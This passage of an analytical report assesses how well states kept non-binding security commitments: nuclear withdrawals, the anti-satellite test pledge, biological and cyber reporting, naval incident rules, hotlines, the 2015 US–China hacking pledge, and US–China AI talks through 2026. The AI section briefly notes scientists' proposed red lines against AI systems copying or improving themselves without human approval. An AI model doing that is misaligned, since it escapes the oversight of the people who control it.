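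Without verification, analysts could not later tell whether Russia had kept its word. Neither side had said how many weapons it started with, and Yeltsin had promised cuts as fractions, such as a third of the sea-based warheads. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ran from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. Russian officials later said they had cut it by three quarters, which would leave 3,000 to 5,500. Analysts' estimates of what Russia actually kept ranged from 1,000 to 6,000.

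In 2004 a State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these were goodwill gestures, not obligations. Russia has since deployed new short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin said that he had sent tactical warheads to Belarus. The United States' promise to keep tactical nuclear weapons off its ships applied only in normal circumstances, and Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

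### Destroying satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. Five months earlier, a Russian test had left more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. China's test in 2007 had produced more than 3,500 pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. By January 2025, 37 other states had made the same promise, each as a unilateral political declaration. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the promise, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

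Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) names only four states that have tested anti-satellite missiles against satellites: China, India, Russia and the United States. Of these, only the United States has pledged to stop. The other 37 states that made the pledge had never conducted such a test, which is a very strong selection effect.

The American record is weak evidence too. The United States had destroyed a satellite with a missile only twice in the 37 years before the pledge, in 1985 and 2008. At that rate, the chance of no American test in the next four and a half years was about 78 per cent even without a pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that Washington had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a dedicated weapon of this kind, and that the pledge's wording allows its development. Secure World Foundation agrees that the pledge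 does not prevent building the weapons or using them in a war, and considers their military use limited. *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also considers their military use limited.

The competition has since moved to weapons that the pledge does not mention. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* (2026) reports that a US military official confirmed the Chinese test in early December. The pledge could still help if it makes the next debris-producing test more embarrassing for India or China, but neither has joined it. The United States could also abandon its promise quickly, since Congress has never written the restraint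 into law, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

Between 2010 and 2016 leaders of about 50 states met four times, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again, to discuss how to keep nuclear material from terrorists. The communiqués were non-binding. The organisers asked each government to bring a specific promise of its own, which diplomats called a "house gift". Governments typically promised to return highly enriched uranium to the country that had supplied it, convert a research reactor to safer fuel or ratify a treaty.

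At the first summit, 30 states made 67 such promises, and outside analysts judged that they had carried out about 80 per cent of them by the second. By 2016 the White House counted more than 260 promises from the first three summits, nearly three quarters of them fulfilled. Like the G7 scores, these rates are flawed because governments chose their own tasks.

The number of states holding at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material is a better measure. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also campaigned for the summits, it fell from 52 in 1992 to 32 at the start of 2012, or one state a year. It then fell to 22 by 2018, or between one and two a year, and was still 22 in 2023. The decline sped up during the summits and stopped after them. But the summits may not be the cause, because the United States had already increased its spending on removals in 2004, and most states that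 still hold material want to keep it.

Ukraine is the clearest case of the summits' influence. American officials had tried for years to persuade it to give up its highly enriched uranium. President Viktor Yanukovych promised to do so at the 2010 summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before the next one. The summits gave Ukraine a deadline, but part of its motive was a new research facility from the United States. Belarus made a similar promise in December 2010 but suspended it the following August, after the United States imposed sanctions over the Belarusian government's treatment of the opposition. In 2014 Japan promised to send away more than 500 kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that its researchers had valued, and did so within two years.

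President Obama said in 2016 that the Nuclear Security Summit effort had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of nuclear material, enough for over 150 weapons. That was roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's stock. Military programmes hold more than four fifths of the stock, but the summits hardly addressed them, and Russia did not attend the last one. The small civilian stores may have mattered more for stopping terrorists than their weight suggests, because many were poorly guarded.

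### Biological returns and cyber contacts

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding ban, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members supplemented it with a politically binding agreement to report to one another each year on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the reports to cover vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

Filling in the Biological Weapons Convention's annual forms takes some staff time and doesn't require states to give up any weapons, yet for three decades fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year. The share passed one half only in the early 2020s. Publishing the returns is optional, and fewer than half of the governments that file do so. Many of the states that don't file are poor countries with little to declare and few officials to declare it, so a missing return is more often due to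 neglect than concealment.

The Soviet Union filed false returns. From 1987 it described defensive research while a secret organisation called Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to develop and produce plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. It also continued to blame tainted meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people, when the cause was a leak from a military plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. In its 1992 return, Russia admitted that an offensive programme had continued until that March, but it left out much of what the defectors had described. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme.

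Filing a false return, as the Soviet Union did, is worse than filing none, because it gives a cheating state a document to cite. Other states could check the Soviet return only by visiting the laboratories, which the procedure did not allow.

Cyber measures have the same weakness. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025), a study for the European think tank interface, maps how members of six organisations carry out their promises. The promises are all voluntary, and none has a dedicated verification mechanism. The OSCE has the longest record, having adopted 11 measures in 2013 and five more in 2016.

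| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Name a national contact for cyber incidents (OSCE) | About 60 per cent of states in 2015; all but one of 57 by 2025 |
| Join the UN's global directory of contacts | 92 states in May 2024; about 120 by mid-2025 |
| Answer the UN's test messages within 48 hours | 60 to 70 per cent in 2024 |
| Adopt a national scale for the severity of incidents (OSCE) | 35 of 57 states have one or are developing one |
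| Agree on common definitions (OSCE) | A glossary of more than 2,000 national terms; states gave up on agreeing common ones |
| Consult another state suspected of an attack (OSCE) | Two exercises; no real case |

If the same share of contacts answered today, the UN could expect a prompt reply from about 40 per cent of its members. The OSCE does better partly because its staff test the contacts twice a year and bring them together for training. The Czech Republic used the network to warn others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Germany has used it to share information on major incidents since May 2022.

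Pleil classes the consultation procedure as widely implemented because states have agreed on it and practised it. That rating is generous, since no state has used the procedure in a real crisis. She is more careful about severity scales, noting that European Union law had already led almost all EU members to adopt them. Her study measures whether states completed the agreed administrative steps, the third rung of the ladder, not whether they attack each other less. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the OSCE, yet about an hour before the 2022 invasion, hackers whom Western governments identified as Russian disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial hacking is easier to test because it specified the conduct that was supposed to stop.

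### Cheap and visible, costly and hidden

The table sorts the main promises by what they asked of a state at the time and by whether outsiders could see a breach.

| | Outsiders can see a breach | Outsiders cannot easily see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Nearly all OSCE states named a cyber contact; all 38 pledging states refrained from destroying satellites | About half of states file biological returns, and nobody checks the contents |
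| **Costly** | The Soviet Union and France resumed nuclear tests openly; suppliers refused India until they changed the rule | The Soviet Union ran a weapons programme behind its biological returns; doubts remain about Russian short-range warheads |

States behaved best in the top left cell, as Downs and colleagues would expect. In the bottom row, where promises had become a burden, governments seldom cheated in secret if others could see a breach. Moscow announced in 1961 that it was leaving, Russia and China reinterpreted the rule for reactor sales, the United States did the same for drones, and Washington asked for an exemption for India. These moves weaken a rule, but other governments know about them. When others could not see the breach, the Soviet Union kept signing commitments and lied about keeping them. A promise that outsiders can monitor may therefore be worth making even if a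 state will one day abandon it, because its rivals will know when it does.

Sorting the cases this way risks circularity, because analysts may call a promise easy to keep just because the state kept it. The 1991 withdrawals are the hardest case to place. They were enormous and nobody could verify them, yet both sides carried out most of what they had announced. They fit the table only if the weapons had already become a burden. The best evidence for that is the situation in Europe in 1991, which analysts can judge without knowing whether the promises were kept.

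Russia has dropped binding duties too, as it did when it left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. In December 2026 it told the United Nations that it would no longer report its military satellites, which violates the Registration Convention, a 50-year-old treaty (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). Filing the reports costs almost nothing, and radar operators elsewhere can track most of the satellites anyway, so Russia gave up a cheap and visible duty. It did so openly, as governments had done with non-binding commitments.

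## Hotlines, encounter rules and a cyber pledge: incident records between rivals

When two warships pass very close to each other, both crews know it, and usually someone has a camera. Encounters between rival forces are therefore better documented than hidden warheads, and analysts can compare the number of dangerous ones before and after an agreement. The longest such record concerns a binding agreement. It gives a rough idea of how much rules can achieve, which helps in judging the looser rules that the United States later agreed with China.

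### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews trailed each other's ships, flew low over them and sometimes hit them. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan in 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, as it turned for another pass over the carrier USS *Essex*. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It binds both countries under international law, although Nixon concluded it without a Senate vote.

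*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the rules, which are short. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision and must not hinder a carrier that is launching aircraft. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots may not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must warn sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activity on the high seas. Moscow also wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so captains had to use their judgement.

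Officers from the two navies meet every year, without diplomats, to review the latest incidents. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) reports that each navy sent its complaints to the other's attaché well beforehand so that the accused side could investigate, and that both brought photographs, charts and logs. The navies kept the discussions private, so neither had a reason to posture.

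The reviews continued even when relations were bad. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that in spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet crews of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans went, but declined the usual lavish outings.

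In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when his officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He added that after Soviet officers complained, American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Both are behavioural changes on the fourth rung of the ladder.

The counts are less precise than they look. The first two in the table come from Chai, who took them from work by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. The third comes from the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book of the same name.

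| Period | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Over 100 a year | "Serious" US–Soviet incidents |
| June 1982 to June 1983 | About 40 | "Potentially dangerous" US–Soviet incidents |
| 1972 to 2016 | Over 300 in all, or about 7 a year | "Reportable" incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies |

The first two rows suggest a fall of about 60 per cent, but the third shows how much the figures depend on the definition used. The sources also disagree on timing. Pedrozo places the drop from 100 to 40 two years after the agreement took effect, whereas Chai traces the figure of 40 to a statement by Lehman about 1982–83. Chai's version is easier to check. If it is right, the two figures are more than a decade apart, and both navies could have become more careful for other reasons in that time.

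The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 strengthens the case. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. The Soviet navy was also spending more time far from home than in the 1960s, so the two fleets were not simply meeting less often.

Meanwhile, collisions continued where the rules did not apply. The agreement leaves out submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine struck the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. It covers only the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships in waters Moscow claimed off Crimea. This contrast suggests that the rules restrained captains and probably caused much of the decline in incidents.

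Even where the rules applied, crews did not always follow them. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery work, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The history is also one-sided because Winkler used almost no Russian sources, as McKinney (2019) points out in another review of *Incidents at Sea*. American manoeuvres that frightened Soviet captains may therefore be missing from the record.

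The agreement suited both navies because each wanted to sail wherever it liked without losing ships, so the problem was largely one of assurance. The two governments also settled their dispute over Crimea. In 1989 Moscow accepted that warships may pass peacefully through territorial waters without permission, so Washington let its demonstrations there lapse.

The reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, though not every year. The navies skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) dates the last consultation to May 2021. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The binding rules did not prevent the collision, but the Russian defence minister spoke to his American counterpart the next day.

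### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Nikita Khrushchev broadcast one reply to President Kennedy on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum creating a direct link between their capitals, which at first used teleprinters. The memorandum is legally binding, but it commits them only to keeping the line in working order, not to using it or telling the truth on it.

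*Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) reconstructs the hotline's use in two Middle Eastern wars from American documents and memoirs from both sides. Before the June 1967 war, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin took five days to answer one letter from President Lyndon Johnson, threatened to help the victims of any Israeli attack, and ignored the next letter. Once the fighting began, he turned to the hotline, and the two men exchanged 19 messages in six days.

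The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that he was sending forces to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin believed him and passed the assurance on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten "an independent decision" that might bring the superpowers into a clash, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the fighting. The war ended soon afterwards.

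In October 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages, but only eight went over the hotline. By then ordinary diplomatic channels were faster. Simon and Simon argue that leaders kept using the line because it had become a symbol of trust, which let them take each other's words as sincere for a few days despite their general distrust. Brezhnev used it on 23 October, when Israel ignored a ceasefire, and again on 26 October, after Nixon had put American forces on higher alert and discussed Brezhnev's private letter at a press conference.

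The argument explains why leaders chose a slower channel, but it is hard to test. Simon and Simon picked two crises that ended well, so they cannot show what happens when the line fails. They also had few Soviet sources, and they accept that deterrence, the military balance and pressure on Israel helped to end both wars. The assurance about the *Liberty* was believable partly because Moscow could check it against its own intelligence, which showed no sign that American forces were joining the war. The trust that the hotline gave Brezhnev on 23 October 1973 was gone within a day because Israel kept fighting.

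Miller (2024) lists further limits. Leaders can send threats or false information down a hotline, and using it can speed up a crisis that would benefit from delay. Jimmy Carter claimed to have used the hotline for some of his toughest language, and in March 1977 he used it to push for progress in arms talks when there was no crisis. In a later study of those years, Simon and Simon found that Brezhnev occasionally objected to such breaches of custom but never explicitly asked Carter to return to the customary use.

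### American and Chinese forces at sea and in the air

Washington and Beijing signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It is binding but requires only consultation, through regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. It has no rules for captains or pilots.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew for 11 days. Chinese officials left the US ambassador's first calls unanswered for hours. The ambassador eventually negotiated the crew's release. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

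Chinese conduct improved for a while. Pedrozo, who advised the American side in investigations under the 1998 agreement, reports that Chinese pilots flew later interceptions more safely and that the Chinese navy challenged American ships less often. But the harassment moved to vessels outside military command. In March 2009 three Chinese government ships and two cargo ships surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, a surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag its sonar cable and then stopped in its path. An analyst who counted only encounters between the two navies would have recorded an improvement. The pilot's death may have done more than the talks to make interceptions safer.

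Many officers and scholars wanted the United States and China to copy the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo opposed this, partly because it would give China's navy a status it had not earned. That argument is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. Pedrozo's stronger point concerns the law of the sea. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free movement, whereas China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, which the United States rejects. If Beijing wants American surveillance to stop, dangerous interceptions help it by making surveillance riskier. By agreeing to safety rules, China would give up a useful tool and get nothing it wants in return.

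The two governments tried non-binding rules instead. In April 2014 more than 20 navies, including theirs, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao. That November Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on behaviour when ships meet, and in 2015 officials added an annex on aircraft. Much of the content resembles the 1972 rules. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls these understandings "ambiguous and voluntary" and suggests replacing them with a binding agreement.

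The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) lists over 180 "coercive and risky" interceptions of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023. Some Chinese pilots flew too close, and others released flares or chaff (strips of metal that confuse radar). Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon official for the region, said this was more than in the previous decade, in remarks republished by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. Interceptions therefore rose from fewer than 18 a year to about 90, at least a fivefold increase, under encounter rules that both governments had accepted.

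| Period | Rules and talks | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Consultation agreement only | Collision off Hainan |
| 2002–13 | The same | Safer interceptions in the air; civilian ships harass American vessels |
| Autumn 2011 to autumn 2021 | Code and memoranda from 2014 | Fewer than 180 risky interceptions in ten years |
| Autumn 2021 to autumn 2023 | The same, but Beijing suspends talks in August 2022 | Over 180 in two years |
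| From late 2023 | Talks resume | Far fewer against American aircraft; some against allies |

The Pentagon decides which flights count as risky, and it published its figures, with videos, to put pressure on Beijing, but a change in labelling is unlikely to account for a fivefold rise. Ratner called the flights "a centralized and concerted campaign" to force the United States to change lawful operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon raises alarm over Chinese military’s ‘sharp increase in coercive and risky’*. Beijing says American spy flights near its coast create the danger. On either account, the pilots were not confused about the rules, so clearer signals would not have helped.

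Dangerous encounters at sea also continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In June 2023 another Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China's air and maritime coercion*.

By then the two militaries were barely speaking. Beijing had cancelled several sets of talks in August 2022, after US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. These included meetings under the 1998 agreement, so a binding duty to consult proved no more durable than the voluntary contacts. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China's defence ministry refused the call, saying Washington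 had not created the right atmosphere. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, told reporters he had been asking to talk to two Chinese regional commanders for two and a half years without success.

Chinese officials say that a hotline works like a seat belt that encourages the driver to speed, because it lets American forces operate close to China at less risk. Beijing therefore withholds contact when it is angry. The US Navy nearly withheld a review for the same reason in 1980, but its lawyers persuaded it that a review was most useful when there was something to complain about.

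Cutting off talks did not cause the rise in risky flights, which had begun the previous autumn. Resuming them does not seem to have caused the decline either. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023. The top generals spoke that December, the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, and regional commanders spoke in September 2024. But by January 2024 Aquilino was reporting that dangerous interceptions of American aircraft had all but stopped. If Beijing was directing the flights, it could simply order them to stop, and the summit gave it a reason to.

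Talks continued after Donald Trump returned to office. The maritime group met in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. The two defence ministers met in Malaysia and agreed to set up more channels. In September 2026 the governments also promised an AI incident channel.

America's allies have seen less improvement. The Pentagon's total for 2021–23 is nearly 300 incidents when allied aircraft are included, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military involved in over 180 ‘coercive and risky’ incidents against US*. In February and October 2025 Chinese fighters released flares close to Australian patrol aircraft, and that December fighters from a Chinese carrier aimed their radar at Japanese jets. Australia and Japan had both adopted the 2014 code. Chinese pilots seem to have become more careful with the United States, which their leaders were courting, and this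 suggests that politics influenced them more than the rules did.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Governments routinely steal each other's military secrets, and neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to stop. Before 2015, the United States complained that Chinese military units also stole designs and business plans and gave them to Chinese companies. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit, he and Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also set up twice-yearly ministerial talks on cybercrime. The pledge is non-binding and has no verification mechanism, but compliance is unusually easy to test because its text specifies the conduct that should stop and private companies were already counting break-ins.

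The main count comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese government. It found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 hit networks in the United States and 80 hit networks in 25 other countries. According to SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*, FireEye's monthly count of active break-ins fell from over 60 in 2013 to fewer than five by early 2016.

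FireEye found that the decline in Chinese cyber-espionage began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and Reuters reported that the steepest drop came in the summer before the leaders met. People who compared only the end points concluded that the pledge had worked. In June 2016, security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word, in a story Fortune published as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

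If the decline was steady, the pledge explains little of it. If the count was 60 in June 2014 and 5 in February 2016, and fell by the same proportion each month, about 12 per cent, it would have reached about 9 by September 2015. Some 51 of the 55 break-ins that disappeared would then have done so before the pledge, and the existing trend would account for the last four.

The data have flaws that could make the decline look larger than it was. FireEye sees mainly its own customers' networks, and victims discover break-ins late. FireEye's Mandiant division estimated that intruders it investigated in 2015 had typically been inside for 146 days before anyone noticed. A report published in June 2016 would therefore have missed many of that spring's break-ins, and the lowest months on the chart are the least reliable. But FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason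 to announce a decline.

Several events fit the timing of the decline better than the pledge does. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against officials of a foreign state, and the count began to fall soon afterwards. FireEye's exposure of one military unit in February 2013 had brought no such fall. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers. At the end of August the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies, and within two weeks Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. FireEye suspects that Beijing may have ordered the last drop to avoid embarrassment during Xi's own visit.

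Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, probably including hackers who stole for companies on the side. The decline covered 25 countries besides the United States, which fits this explanation because a promise to Washington gave Beijing little reason to spare firms in Italy or Switzerland. But Chinese hackers may also have feared indictment whichever country they attacked. FireEye credits the reforms, public exposure and American pressure together, and its data cannot show how much each contributed.

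Some hacking continued throughout. In October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that Chinese groups had tried to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the pledge. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into corporate networks over the following nine months. One of them collected files on navigation software from an American technology firm between August 2015 and March 2016. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, so the theft may not have broken the pledge. An outsider could tell only by finding out who used the files.

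In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain and other allies accused Beijing of breaching its commitments. Beijing denied the accusations. The charges covered a campaign that had run for more than a decade, so part of the apparent return to theft was activity that investigators had only recently uncovered.

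Chinese state hacking had also shifted from military units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state hackers as more mature, stealthy and coordinated than five years earlier. Fewer detected break-ins after 2015 could therefore partly reflect better concealment.

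The theft returned as Beijing's reasons for restraint weakened. Washington never imposed the sanctions it had threatened in 2015, and the tariffs it imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 were partly for other reasons, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping the pledge. The ministers' talks had already lapsed after three meetings under Obama and one, under a new name, in October 2017. Most likely, pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the theft, and the pledge recorded a concession that Beijing had already decided to make and that lasted about as long as its reasons for making it.

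The pledge did have some effects of its own. China publicly accepted for the first time that stealing for companies differs from ordinary spying, and within two months the G20 leaders, including Xi, had adopted similar wording. Because China had now renounced such theft, American and allied officials could accuse it in 2018 of breaking a promise. To get the pledge, Obama shelved the sanctions, which were probably the better tool for limiting the theft.

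## What the US–China AI talks have produced so far

The United States and China have held few official meetings on AI. Their main texts are only a few sentences long, and none is legally binding. Analysts have counted incidents involving warships and hackers before and after agreements, but nobody can yet do the same for AI. It is still possible to take the meetings in order and compare what the governments said with what they then did.

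### Experts before officials

Unofficial talks came first. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Two of its leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, wrote in 2020 that the group had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how to keep those weapons under human control. Both still knew senior officials, but neither could make commitments on behalf of a government.

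Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese colleagues, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

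Two years later Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, a modest version of what the scientists had asked for. This sequence is consistent with unofficial talks influencing official ones, but the scientists were not the only ones asking. In the week of the September 2026 summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged the UN Security Council to support rapid warnings about AI incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). By then the US Treasury had made its own proposal to China. The public record does not show where the Treasury got the idea.

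Other expert groups have worked on less alarming subjects. In October 2025, US and Chinese delegates to a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI carries systemic risks that no country can deal with alone, according to a joint text published by the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). Tsinghua CISS suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk, although it helps run some of those channels. The claim is most plausible for the period from mid-2024 to mid-2026, when the governments held no official AI talks but the experts kept meeting.

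### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 (Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). Press reports beforehand predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but the leaders promised only to talk. Tsinghua researchers who later wrote about the agenda expected talks on subjects such as crime and terrorism to be more productive than talks on defence, according to CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.

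The first meeting took six months to arrange. The foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, had to announce it again in April 2024, as VOV World reported, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). They issued no joint text and set no date for another session.

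The talks ran into trouble partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people for different purposes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American team, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator played only supporting roles. In its reading, Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The official summaries fit this reading, with the Americans raising China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complaining about American restrictions on their technology.

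In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi themselves made the only substantive statement of the Biden years, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, and each government included the statement in its own summary of the meeting. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

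The Lima statement probably changed little for the United States, which had already committed in 2022, with Britain and France, to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had not made that commitment jointly with the United States before. But China is not known to have planned to let a machine decide on a launch, and outsiders can't inspect its nuclear command system to check.

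The Geneva channel did not continue after Biden left office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed it, and the State Department post that had helped lead the talks also disappeared. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

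### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

For Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides had planned to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by people outside government, according to American press reports cited by The Wire China. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Expectations were low. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new channels, and a Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework for co-operation "unrealistic".

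The first session took place in New York on 20 September, four months later, as part of an eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)).

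By 26 September Beijing had agreed to the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. It had moved from silence to agreement in less than a week, which is quick for a government that had let the Geneva talks lapse. But the agreement was one sentence with no details. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh, and also reports that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

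*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints the American and Chinese texts together, and they differ in small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese text, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. Using the new term would have been easy, so Beijing either dropped the promise at once or never made it.

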